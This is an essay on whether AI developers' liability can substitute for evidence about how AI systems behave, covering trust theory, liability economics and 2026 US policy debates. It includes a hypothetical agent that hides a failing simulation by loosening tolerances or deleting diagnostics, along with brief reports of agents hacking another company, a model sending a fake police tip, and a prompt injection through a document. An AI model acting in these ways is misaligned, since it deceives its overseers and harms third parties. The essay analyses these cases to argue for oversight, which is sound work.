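# Whether trust in AI developers can substitute for trust in AI systems

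## What it means to trust a machine through its maker

Trust through the developer means relying on an AI system because the company that made it stands to lose if the system does harm. People already treat older machines this way. A passenger boards an airliner without forming any view of its autopilot. She can't inspect the software, and would probably learn nothing from it if she could. But she vaguely knows that a crash would bring lawsuits against the manufacturer and the airline, drive away their customers, and force the regulator that approved the aircraft to answer to angry legislators. She is willing to fly because all of them have strong reasons to prevent a crash.

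With AI the maker matters even more, because the threats that deter people don't work on the system itself. It has no money to pay in damages, no career to ruin and no liberty to lose. If somebody has to fear the consequences, the obvious candidate is the developer, meaning the person or company that trains the model or substantially modifies it. There are two main alternatives to relying on the developer's liability. The first is to require evidence of how the system itself behaves, from tests, audits or inspection, before anyone relies on it. The second is to make AI systems answerable in their own right. By late 2026 the disagreement had become a policy dispute in the United States, where senior officials argue that liability is the best guarantee of safety.

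### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what you expect. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. It covers reliance on people, natural processes, and artefacts such as seat belts and heating systems. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is.

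The best-known proposal is that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, but they trust him only so far as they count on him to want them unharmed. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down, whereas someone you trust can let you down or betray you.

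Good will is not enough, though. Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because she took on more than the parents entrusted to her. The same applies to software that can send email or spend money on someone's behalf, where much of what the user wants is for it to stay within the task it was given.

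On Baier's account, the airline passenger combines trust with mere reliance. She probably supposes that the pilots and engineers do not want her to die, and to that extent she trusts them. Baier lists pilots among the people to whom we entrust our bodily safety with hardly a thought. The passenger's confidence that the manufacturer fears lawsuits is only reliance, like customers' confidence in a shopkeeper's love of profit.

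The political theorist Russell Hardin treats the trusted person's self-interest as part of trust. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted in the terminology database of the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he argues that my trust in you rests on the belief that you have something to gain by looking after my interests. You want our relationship to continue, so you have your own reasons to attend to what I want. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest". A company that sells an AI assistant by monthly subscription seems to fit this account well, since a customer whose assistant keeps making mistakes will cancel.

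Hardin's theory bases trust on a continuing relationship with the person who trusts. It therefore supports customers relying on a company that wants to keep their business, but it gives bystanders much less reason to rely on that company. A pedestrian in the path of a driverless car, for example, has no relationship with the car's developer. If the developer takes her interests into account, it does so because a court or regulator might force it to, or because other people would be appalled if it didn't.

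As a working definition, trust is reliance on a party that could let you down and is answerable for doing so. This includes companies but not clocks, and it leaves open what motive a trustworthy party must have. A firm that behaves well only out of fear can therefore qualify, though Baier and others would find that too generous.

### Whether fear of sanctions counts as trust

A sanction is a loss that others impose on someone for what they did, such as damages, lost business, a withdrawn licence or prison. Much of the scholarly literature holds that confidence based on sanctions is not trust, and is perhaps even its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the basic intuition that we would not need to trust people if we were guaranteed that they would do what we rely on them to do.

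Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi's *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) distinguishes trust from assurance. *Assurance* is the perception that a partner's incentives will lead them to cooperate. *Trust* is a bias in how someone evaluates incomplete information about a partner, a readiness to think better of people than the facts strictly justify. Yamagishi and Yamagishi expected the balance between the two to differ between countries. They assumed that people in Japan deal mostly within long-standing committed relationships, which provide plenty of assurance and leave little need to trust strangers. Their survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of their predictions. Americans reported more trust in other people in general and attached more importance to reputation, while Japanese respondents saw more use in dealing through personal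 relations.

The survey gives some reason to think that assurance and trust differ in practice, but because it measured attitudes, it can't show which protects people better. According to the theory behind it, people who rely on assurance miss any better offers elsewhere, because they deal only with partners whose incentives they can vouch for. This suggests that users who insist on an AI developer with a great deal to lose will end up with large, established companies, whether or not those companies build the safest systems.

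Oliver Williamson, an economist, attacked from another side. His target was the habit among social scientists of describing a calculated risk as trust, and his main exhibit was a loan. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, retells it. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs, and telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London. The bank lent him £200,000 with no contract and no paperwork. The sociologist James Coleman had offered this as a clear case of trust, and yet he explained it as a bet. Write *p* for the chance that the borrower repays, *G* for what the lender gains if he does, and *L* for what the lender loses if he does not. Coleman's rule is to lend when the odds of winning exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain:

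*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

A lender who could lose £200,000 to gain £10,000 should therefore want a probability of repayment above about 95%. Williamson accepted this kind of explanation. He argued that the loan is completely explained by Hambros knowing the shipowner better than other banks did and having the best prospect of his future business, and that talk of trust "merely muddies the waters". He also made the stronger claim that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms". He thought real trust involves no monitoring, is forgiving, and covers the whole relationship or none of it, so he confined it to personal life.

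Cohen thinks this goes too far, and distinguishes what trust is from why someone trusts. On his account, to trust is to rely on another party's commitment, and the reasons for doing so can be entirely practical. A passenger who gets into a taxi relies on a commitment that comes with the driver's job, even if she also knows the odds of it being kept. This account allows for trust in commercial life, but it doesn't support trust through the developer. Cohen says explicitly that a person who relies on a contract that can compel performance, or on incentives and penalties, has not to that extent trusted anyone, so relying on a developer's fear of lawsuits would not count as trust.

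Even if all these critics are right that the passenger's attitude is "assurance" rather than trust, she still has to decide whether to board, and the name doesn't affect whether the manufacturer's fear of ruin makes the aircraft safer. Assurance may even be preferable. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* that institutional mechanisms generally secure cooperation more dependably than faith in other people's trustworthiness. Sanctions are also far from a guarantee. An airline that would pay enormous damages can still have a crash, so the passenger can still be let down, which is the feature of trust that the encyclopedia's argument depends on.

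Part of the objection still holds, and it matters for AI. Good will, where it exists, works even when nobody is looking, whereas an incentive works only while the threat behind it is credible. So anyone who relies on a developer because of what it stands to lose has to ask whether it would really suffer that loss, and ask again when circumstances change.

### The assistant and its developer

If trust requires motives, an AI system may be the wrong kind of thing to trust at all. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's guiding idea of "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, sets out a common way round the difficulty. On this view "trust in technology" is a figure of speech for trust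 in the people behind it. Someone who crosses a bridge and trusts it not to collapse is trusting its builders and whoever maintains it. (Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, holds that nobody should trust AI in the first place.)

Other philosophers do not require motives for trust. Zanotti and colleagues describe one such account, designed for medical AI. On this account, a physician watches how a system performs, updates her beliefs as she goes, and trusts it once she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about what it can do. This kind of trust rests on the system's record and need not involve its maker.

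Comparing an AI system to a bridge is slightly misleading. When a bridge falls down, the cause can usually be traced to someone who drew the wrong beam or skipped an inspection, but an AI developer can sincerely want one thing and train a system that does another. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study mostly by researchers at Google, therefore treat trust in the assistant and trust in its developer separately. They use "trust" broadly, to include plain reliance on software. They use "developer" to mean the organisation, since hardly any users can judge the individual engineers.

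They also divide trust by its content. *Competence trust* is confidence that an assistant has the skills to do what it should, and will not do what it should not. *Alignment trust* is confidence that the assistant, its developer or both have the right motives and commitments towards the user, so that the technology serves the user's interests. A person can easily have either kind without the other. For example, a user might trust a financial assistant's skill but suspect that it favours its maker's own funds.

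Two of their examples show why the object of trust matters as much as its content. In one, a developer fine-tunes a medical assistant (trains it further on a narrower body of material) using posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. The assistant's advice sounds convincing but is unsafe, which the developer never wanted. In the other, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but it is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for the privilege. The system does exactly what its developer intended, and the user was mistaken about the developer.

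The prospect of a large enough penalty could make the travel company choose differently. The medical developer made no bad choice of that kind, so a penalty could only make it look harder for a fault it did not know about. That helps if the developer can find and fix the fault.

Gabriel and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about inferring a developer's motives from its market position. Companies have an incentive to serve their users, who might otherwise leave, but that incentive competes with other business aims. Medicine, by contrast, has long-standing norms about what makes a good doctor. Users cannot easily see what a system optimises for or which safety checks the company ran. Gabriel and colleagues therefore call for safeguards in the assistant's design, published evidence for developers' claims, and outside bodies that can hold developers to account, rather than relying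 on trust in the developer alone.

### The parties, the sanctions and the question

The airliner's manufacturer, airline and passenger have rough counterparts in AI. They are the developer; the *deployer*, the person or company that puts the system to use; and the *user*, who gives it tasks or takes its answers. One company may be both developer and deployer, as when it offers its own chatbot to the public, but often they are separate. A hospital, for example, might build a triage service on a model it rents from someone else. Gabriel and colleagues point out that this is awkward when something goes wrong, because the developer controls the underlying model but may struggle to foresee every application, while the deployer knows the application but may lack full access to the model.

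Arguments about developers rely mostly on three sanctions. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it owes them however careful it was. *Reputation* works without a court, through customers, investors and staff who leave once they hear what happened. *Licensing* requires official permission for an activity, which a regulator can refuse, make conditional or withdraw, so it can take effect before anyone gets hurt.

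A developer's *exposure* is what it stands to lose from any sanctions. Exposure is real only if there is an *accountable party*, a person or organisation that a court or regulator can identify, summon and force to bear the loss.

The airline passenger example does not show that trust in developers can *substitute* for trust in AI systems, which is a much stronger claim than that lawsuits and bad press are worth having. The passenger knows that the manufacturer risks both if a plane fails, but she also knows that a regulator examined the aircraft and that planes routinely land safely. Without the regulator's examination and the safety record, it is far from obvious that she should board.

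In Coleman's terms, a developer's liability might help a user in two ways. The threat of having to pay may make the developer more careful, which raises *p*, the chance that the system performs. Any payment also reduces *L*, the user's loss. A user who would be fully compensated might sensibly use a system she expects to fail, but she would be relying on insurance rather than trusting the system. Insurance also can't compensate her if the failure kills her.

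"Substitute" therefore means that a reasonable person could rely on the system knowing only what its developer stands to lose, without having seen any test results, audit or track record. She may infer that the developer tested the system carefully, but only on the ground that a company with so much at stake would have done so. The question is whether that knowledge alone can justify enough confidence in the system's behaviour for her intended use.

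## The case for relying on what the developer stands to lose

Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is nobody's peer, so on her definition nobody can trust it. She also thinks people shouldn't need to trust a system to use it, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to perform its task, and only that task. When the system causes damage, a court can hold the people behind it responsible.

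She insists on human beings because of how legal punishment works. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. Nobody knows how to build an AI system that would be influenced by those losses the way a person, or even another social animal, is.

Companies don't suffer either, and courts often fine them. But a fine on a company hurts people, since shareholders lose money and managers lose bonuses or jobs. If an AI system were a legal person, its makers could leave it with the debts and keep the profits. Bryson calls this "the ultimate shell company", and she expects corrupt people to push for AI systems to be made legal persons.

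Bryson argues that systems can be held accountable even if they are complex, learn from data and act with some autonomy, though many people think this is hopeless. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the people inside them also learn and act autonomously, and their brains are far harder to inspect than any software. Auditors do this by keeping records of who did what and why. Her best example is the driverless car. She wrote in 2018 that within a week of every death involving one, the world knew what the car had perceived, how it had interpreted its sensor readings and why it had acted as it did. She admits that the car industry is well regulated, and that not all AI meets the standards of driverless cars.

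So Bryson proposes that all software developers be liable for harm unless they can prove due diligence, with records of who wrote which code and why, which software and data they used, how they tested the system before release and how they monitored it afterwards. Her proposal only partly supports the view that a developer's exposure can replace evidence about its system, because she wants both and uses liability to get the evidence. Officials in Washington have since come closer to relying on exposure alone.

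### Liability instead of approval

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that Congress should refuse. He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026).

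Bessent had conflated two requests. Wright (2026) reports in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that Amodei's essay proposed a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that competitors could legally discuss safety. But the charge had some basis in the conduct of another company, OpenAI, which had supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

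A week later Bessent told CNBC that humans, not AI, are responsible for the technology's risks. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the company's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, also quotes him ridiculing the idea of a lab warning of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to relieve it of liability. He said the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

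David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarises his view: product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Sacks also thinks the danger is smaller than the companies say. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the current fears as becoming "a panic". This makes his position easier to hold, because a remedy that comes after an accident is much more acceptable to someone who expects only ordinary accidents.

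There are good reasons to prefer liability to an approval regime. A developer knows more about its own model than any official does, and liability lets it choose its own precautions instead of following a checklist written for older models. Judges can also apply old rules to new kinds of harm without waiting for a legislature. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* and suggests that liability law may be the best tool available for governing AI. Bessent adds that the largest labs could capture a regulator and use it against smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think the courts may turn out to be the industry's most powerful regulator whatever Congress does.

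None of this shows that liability is enough by itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued in a book that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he complains that people on the "technolibertarian right" now present liability as an argument against regulation. That doesn't follow, since a driver can owe damages for running someone over and still need a licence. Sacks would have to show that the threat of damages makes regulation unnecessary.

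### Five conditions

A user who knows only what the developer stands to lose has to infer that it would lose more from a failure than it would spend on preventing one, and so has probably prevented it. For that inference to work, five things have to be true:

1. A court or regulator can identify the developer.
2. It can reach the developer, by summoning it and enforcing a judgment against it.
3. The developer has enough to lose.
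4. The developer could have prevented the harm.
5. The sanction is for a harm that money can repair.

A large American company selling a chatbot to Americans easily meets the first three. Everyone knows who made the product, and the company has an address, lawyers and a lot of money to lose. Anthropic, for example, paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion in what VandeHei and Allen call the biggest copyright settlement in history. A start-up with little money or an anonymous developer would not meet all three.

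It is harder to judge whether liability prevents harm. If a developer can't find the fault in its system, the threat of larger damages may not help. The best reply, suggested by Bessent's remark about slowing down, is that the developer can still prevent harm by not releasing the system, and will do so if it would have to pay for the consequences. Liability can therefore work even where nobody knows how to fix the fault, provided that the developer suspects there is one and is able to keep the system in the laboratory.

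The condition about money matters because damages are supposed to compensate the victim as well as deter the developer. They can do both for a wrecked car or a month's lost wages. After a death, they can't compensate the person who died, but they may still deter. In Bessent's extinction example they could do neither, because no court would be left to award them, and a developer that considered only its liability would have no more to fear from killing everyone than from a smaller disaster that bankrupted it.

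The inference also assumes that the developer estimates its risks sensibly. A company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will expect to pay nothing, however severe the law is, so it will spend little on safety.

### How expected damages become care

Lawyers and economists have a simple model of why liability makes people careful. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *q* the chance that it happens, and *c* what the developer spends on precautions. Raising *c* reduces *q*. The expected harm is *qH*, so a 4% chance of a $50 million loss counts as $2 million.

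Under strict liability, the developer is liable for harm however careful it was, so its expected cost is *c* + *qH*. It will keep adding precautions as long as each one costs less than the expected damages it removes. Under negligence, the developer's expected cost depends on what counts as reasonable care. By the American judge Learned Hand's well-known test, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A developer that takes every such precaution pays only *c*.

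Suppose a developer is about to release a system that could cause a $50 million loss. The developer has already run in-house tests and can also hire a red team (outsiders who try to make the system misbehave), with or without delaying the release by six months.

| Extra precaution | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Developer's expected bill, strict liability | Developer's expected bill, negligence |
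|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Red team | $0.5m | 1% | $0.5m | $1m | $0.5m |
| Red team and delay | $2m | 0.5% | $0.25m | $2.25m | $2m |

The red team costs $0.5 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm, so a court would call it reasonable care. The delay costs another $1.5 million and prevents only $0.25 million more, so a court would not require it. Under either rule, the developer's cheapest choice is the red team alone. The main argument for liability is that it leads even a developer that cares only about itself to buy the sensible amount of safety, without any official telling it to.

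Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining risk. Even with the red team in place, there is a 1% chance of disaster. The victims bear that risk under negligence and the developer bears it under strict liability, which can change whether the developer releases the system at all. Suppose the system would earn $0.8 million before these costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $0.5 million on the red team, releases the system and keeps $0.3 million. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $0.5 million in damages, for an expected loss of $0.2 million, so it doesn't release the system. This is the right outcome, because the expected damage is greater than what the system would earn after paying for the red team.

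Unlike strict liability, negligence requires a court to establish what reasonable care would have been. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have long struggled to do this for software. Strict liability avoids this problem and rewards developers for finding precautions that courts don't know about. American law already applies it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and Weil discusses whether it could also apply to AI development.

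Negligence liability can also punish honesty. VandeHei and Allen observe that product liability turns on what was foreseeable and what the company knew, so the companies that warn most frankly about their systems create the best evidence against themselves. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour. A developer might even avoid running a test for fear of having to hand over the results. Bryson's rule would help, because a developer that had to prove its diligence would need the records for its own defence. Strict liability would also help with ordinary damages, since the court would not have to ask what the developer knew, but punitive damages would still depend on that knowledge.

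Even when liability works as intended, a user who knows that the developer is fully liable can infer that it has taken the precautions worth taking, but not how dangerous the system still is. In the example, the developer behaves impeccably and sells a system with a one in a hundred chance of causing a $50 million loss. If the red team had been more effective, the remaining chance might have been one in a million. Similarly, a company that demolishes buildings with explosives may be very careful, but standing near its work is still dangerous. To find out how much risk remains, somebody has to examine the system.

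The size of the effect is also uncertain. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and legal defences, says that companies have more reason to invest in safety if they may have to pay for negligent design or testing than if they have immunity. The committee states this as a principle and does not measure how much a given threat of liability improves safety.

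### Stopping the developer from blaming the machine

Relying on what developers stand to lose would fail if they could avoid liability by blaming the AI. Air Canada tried something close to this. In 2022 its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to give him the discount because its policy required him to apply before the flight. It argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

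A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline was answering as a deployer for wrong information on its own website, so we can infer little from the case about the company that builds the underlying model. Still, the tribunal refused to create the kind of shell company that Bryson had warned about some six years earlier.

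California has since written this point into law. AB 316, the bill the Senate committee was analysing, took effect in January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. One of its sponsors compared this to the law on dog bites, where a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, adds that AI has no liability insurance or bank account. If a court blamed the machine, the victim would have nobody to collect from and the developer would have no reason to take care.

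The statute leaves developers several defences. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier draft because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, the foreseeability of the harm or the fault of other parties. The final text expressly allows all three. This is fair to defendants, since a company should be able to show that its software did not cause an accident. But foreseeability is a large exception. Although a developer may not argue that its agent acted on its own, it may still argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen what the agent would do, and this argument becomes more plausible the more surprising the agent's behaviour is. In a negligence case, the two defences may amount to much the same thing.

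The European Union holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Claimants have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive treats standalone software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

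American product liability, the law Sacks recommends, is often less strict than its reputation suggests. Ball explains that the 1998 restatement of the law, an influential guide for judges, separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is strictly liable. If the whole range of bottles is too fragile, the defect is in the design, and courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which is more like asking whether the maker was negligent. Most faults in an AI model look like design defects, because every customer gets the same trained model. Sacks's proposal would therefore often leave courts asking what a reasonable developer would have done, the question they find hardest to answer about software.

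Existing American law may also not cover some harms at all. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports doubts among legal experts who spoke to Bloomberg. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. It is unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should pay. Weil, a strong supporter of liability, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

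Two proposals in Congress would fill the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a negligence rule, making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make them pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Either would strengthen Bessent's position considerably, but the need for them counts against Sacks's claim that the discipline already exists. The administration has not relied only on the courts. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

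### Innovation under limited liability

Ball's main objection is that liability may do more harm than good. In Hyperdimensional, he lists innovations that developed with some protection from lawsuits, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media. His most important example is software. Most harms people can sue over are physical, and software companies disclaim responsibility for nearly everything else in contracts that customers have to accept. Ball thinks software has been the main driver of American growth for at least two decades, and that lawsuits could bring this to a dramatic halt.

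His list proves less than it seems to. It doesn't show which of these technologies would have failed without protection, or how many others grew up with none. In some of his cases, the public gave up some of its right to sue, but an official had examined the product first. American regulators reviewed the COVID vaccines before anyone received them, and SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch a rocket. These examples suggest that evidence about a product can partly replace its maker's liability, but they don't support having neither.

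Social media grew with neither, and people disagree about whether to count it as a success. The Children's Advocacy Institute cites the same immunity as the reason social media companies felt free to harm children. Ball is right that the immunity helped the companies grow, but a company's growth is poor evidence that its product is safe, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on the product wants to know.

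Ball also questions the status quo for AI. He asks who should pay when an attacker hides instructions in a document, an AI agent follows them, and a third party loses money. He finds it hard to say that the user should always pay, and he is unsure how much longer AI developers should keep the protection from liability that other software developers have. He warns that courts could remove this protection without any new law, because ordinary liability applies unless a statute says otherwise.

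Ball considers several compromises. Developers could accept a regulator in return for limits on their liability, or escape liability by following industry best practice. More adventurously, he suggests letting AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones, and developers who took part would be shielded from lawsuits. This could work well between a developer and its business customers, who can bargain over price and risk, but it does much less for the pedestrian in front of the driverless car, who never signed a contract. Ball says that the contracts could provide for third parties, but someone other than the two signatories would have to make sure that those provisions were adequate. He also wants developers to publish basic information about their models' training and performance, and would like a thriving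 industry of outside evaluators, because customers need to be able to assess a risk before they can price it.

Ball thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the potential costs are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them rather than spend money to avoid them. He gives no figures for this, but it fits the model above, which depends on the developer multiplying *q* by *H* and taking the result seriously. For these risks he suggests technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophe, or collective insurance like the federally supported scheme for American nuclear power. An insurer would have to quantify the risk before it could set a premium, and Ball says no good quantitative model of catastrophic AI risk exists.

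## The case for requiring evidence about the system itself

An insurer can't price the risk of an AI agent without finding out how the agent behaves, and some writers think everyone who relies on such agents is in much the same position. These writers support letting victims sue developers, but they also want evidence about the system itself before people rely on it. A lawsuit may make a developer pay after harm occurs, but it doesn't tell people beforehand whether the system will cause harm.

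### Deterrence before the act

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) starts from how people delegate work to each other. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, is mainly concerned with agents that run jobs on scientific computers. A laboratory can give an employee access to its supercomputer without believing that she is virtuous, because she decides what to do knowing that she could lose her access or her career for misusing it.

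An AI agent doing her job has no such future to protect. If it causes damage, engineers can retrain it, take away its tools or shut it down, and a court can make the company pay. The penalties fall on the people and organisations around the agent, after it has acted. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch *accountability asymmetry*.

The same mismatch worries lawyers who study government. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, observes that soldiers and civil servants have strong incentives to resist a president's abuses, partly because they lack many of his legal protections, whereas AI systems in their posts "would not fear criminal liability".

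DeBardeleben's main example is a more mundane one, in which a laboratory tells an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. Suppose the simulation failed because of a physical instability, or because a diagnostic showed drift in a quantity that should stay constant, such as total energy. The agent could add numerical damping to smooth the instability away, loosen the convergence tolerance so that the program accepts rougher answers, or remove the diagnostic. Any of these changes might make the job finish, but all of them would hide the evidence that something was wrong.

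A human scientist could take the same short cuts, but she would know that she might face consequences later. DeBardeleben admits that this pressure is often weak and sometimes unfair. Still, it is present before the scientist acts. The agent might correctly predict that a looser tolerance would hide a modelling error and choose it anyway, if its set-up gives a strong enough reward for finishing the job.

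He distinguishes four mechanisms that people tend to confuse. He uses *alignment* to mean shaping a system through training and controls so that it tends to behave acceptably.

| Mechanism | What it acts on | In the simulation example | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model | Makes the agent less inclined to hide failures | Gives the agent nothing to lose |
| Accountability | A human actor | Makes a scientist think twice before loosening a check | Doesn't carry over to software without a career |
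| Liability | The deployer or vendor | Gives the organisation a reason to prevent and repair damage | Reaches the agent only through choices about its deployment |
| Structural trust | The operating set-up | Keeps the agent from removing a diagnostic without independent approval | Doesn't make the agent answerable |

*Structural trust* is his own proposal. He defines trust as willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and bounded the risk. This is closer to plain reliance than to counting on someone who is answerable. The central rule is that the process proposing an action should not be its only reviewer. In the simulation example, one component would propose a change to the settings, and another would compare the change with the diagnostic evidence. Sensitive changes would wait for approval, and the component carrying them out could work only in a restricted area.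 An auditor would later review the record for a gradual weakening of the checks.

### The autopilot reply

DeBardeleben raises an objection to his own argument. People don't try to deter an autopilot; they hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible, and it isn't obvious why an AI agent should be different. He thinks this objection is partly right. Organisations decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority it gets, so he considers their liability important and often necessary, and he doesn't want to blame the model instead.

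He answers that deciding who pays after a failure is different from stopping a bad action before it goes through. Liability protects people beforehand only if the organisation turns its fear of a lawsuit into controls on the agent. Otherwise, he writes, it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact."

Autopilots are also a weak example for relying on liability alone, because a regulator has examined the aircraft too. Even that examination may not be enough once aircraft make more of their own decisions. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that for air taxis without a pilot on board, regulators will also have to define what the aircraft may decide for itself, such as whether it can change route in mid-air.

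But DeBardeleben hasn't answered the best version of the objection. Liability can work without deterring the agent, as it can for a faulty brake pad, if it makes the company lock the diagnostic. His argument shows that precautions must be in place before the agent acts, but not that anyone outside the company needs to check them. To show that, we need some reason to think that a company facing liability would still take too few precautions.

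### When liability produces too little care

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: whether the authorities or the parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In general, liability is favoured when the parties know more about the risk than the authorities do, and regulation is favoured when the party at fault could not pay in full or might escape a lawsuit.

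Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts this into algebra. As before, let *c* be what a developer spends on precautions, *q* the resulting chance of harm and *H* the size of the harm. Now add *s*, the chance that a harmed party sues successfully, and *A*, the most that the developer could pay. Society wants to minimise *c* + *qH*. The developer, under strict liability, minimises

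*c* + *q* × *s* × min(*H*, *A*).

A developer's expected liability matches the harm its system may cause only if a successful suit is certain and the developer can pay for all the damage. Otherwise the developer takes less care than it should.

The developer in the earlier example hired a $0.5 million red team because that saved it $1.5 million in expected damages. If victims would trace the $50 million harm to the developer only three times in ten, it expects to pay $15 million after an accident. Cutting the chance of harm from 4% to 1% then saves it only $0.45 million, which is less than the red team costs, so it doesn't hire one.

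Courts could correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the formula, which is the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. In the example, the award would be about $167 million for a $50 million loss. The court would need to know how often similar harms go untraced, and the developer would need to be able to pay the full award.

Some AI harms are easier to trace than others. When a driverless car hits someone, it is usually clear whose car it was, but discrimination is much harder to spot. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) point out that people often don't realise they have encountered an AI system at all, and that algorithmic discrimination is subtle enough to make lawsuits less likely. Someone refused a loan by a biased system, for example, may never suspect discrimination and so never sue.

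In Shavell's model, regulation also falls short, because the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is and so sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for fairly harmless firms and too lax for dangerous ones. The best policy is usually to combine regulation with liability, setting the minimum standard lower than regulation alone would and relying on liability to push riskier firms beyond it. Adding liability achieves nothing if the threat of it is very weak. Liability alone is best only where firms are certain to be sued and able to pay in full. Sacks's position needs something close to those conditions, and it is hard to believe that all AI developers meet them.

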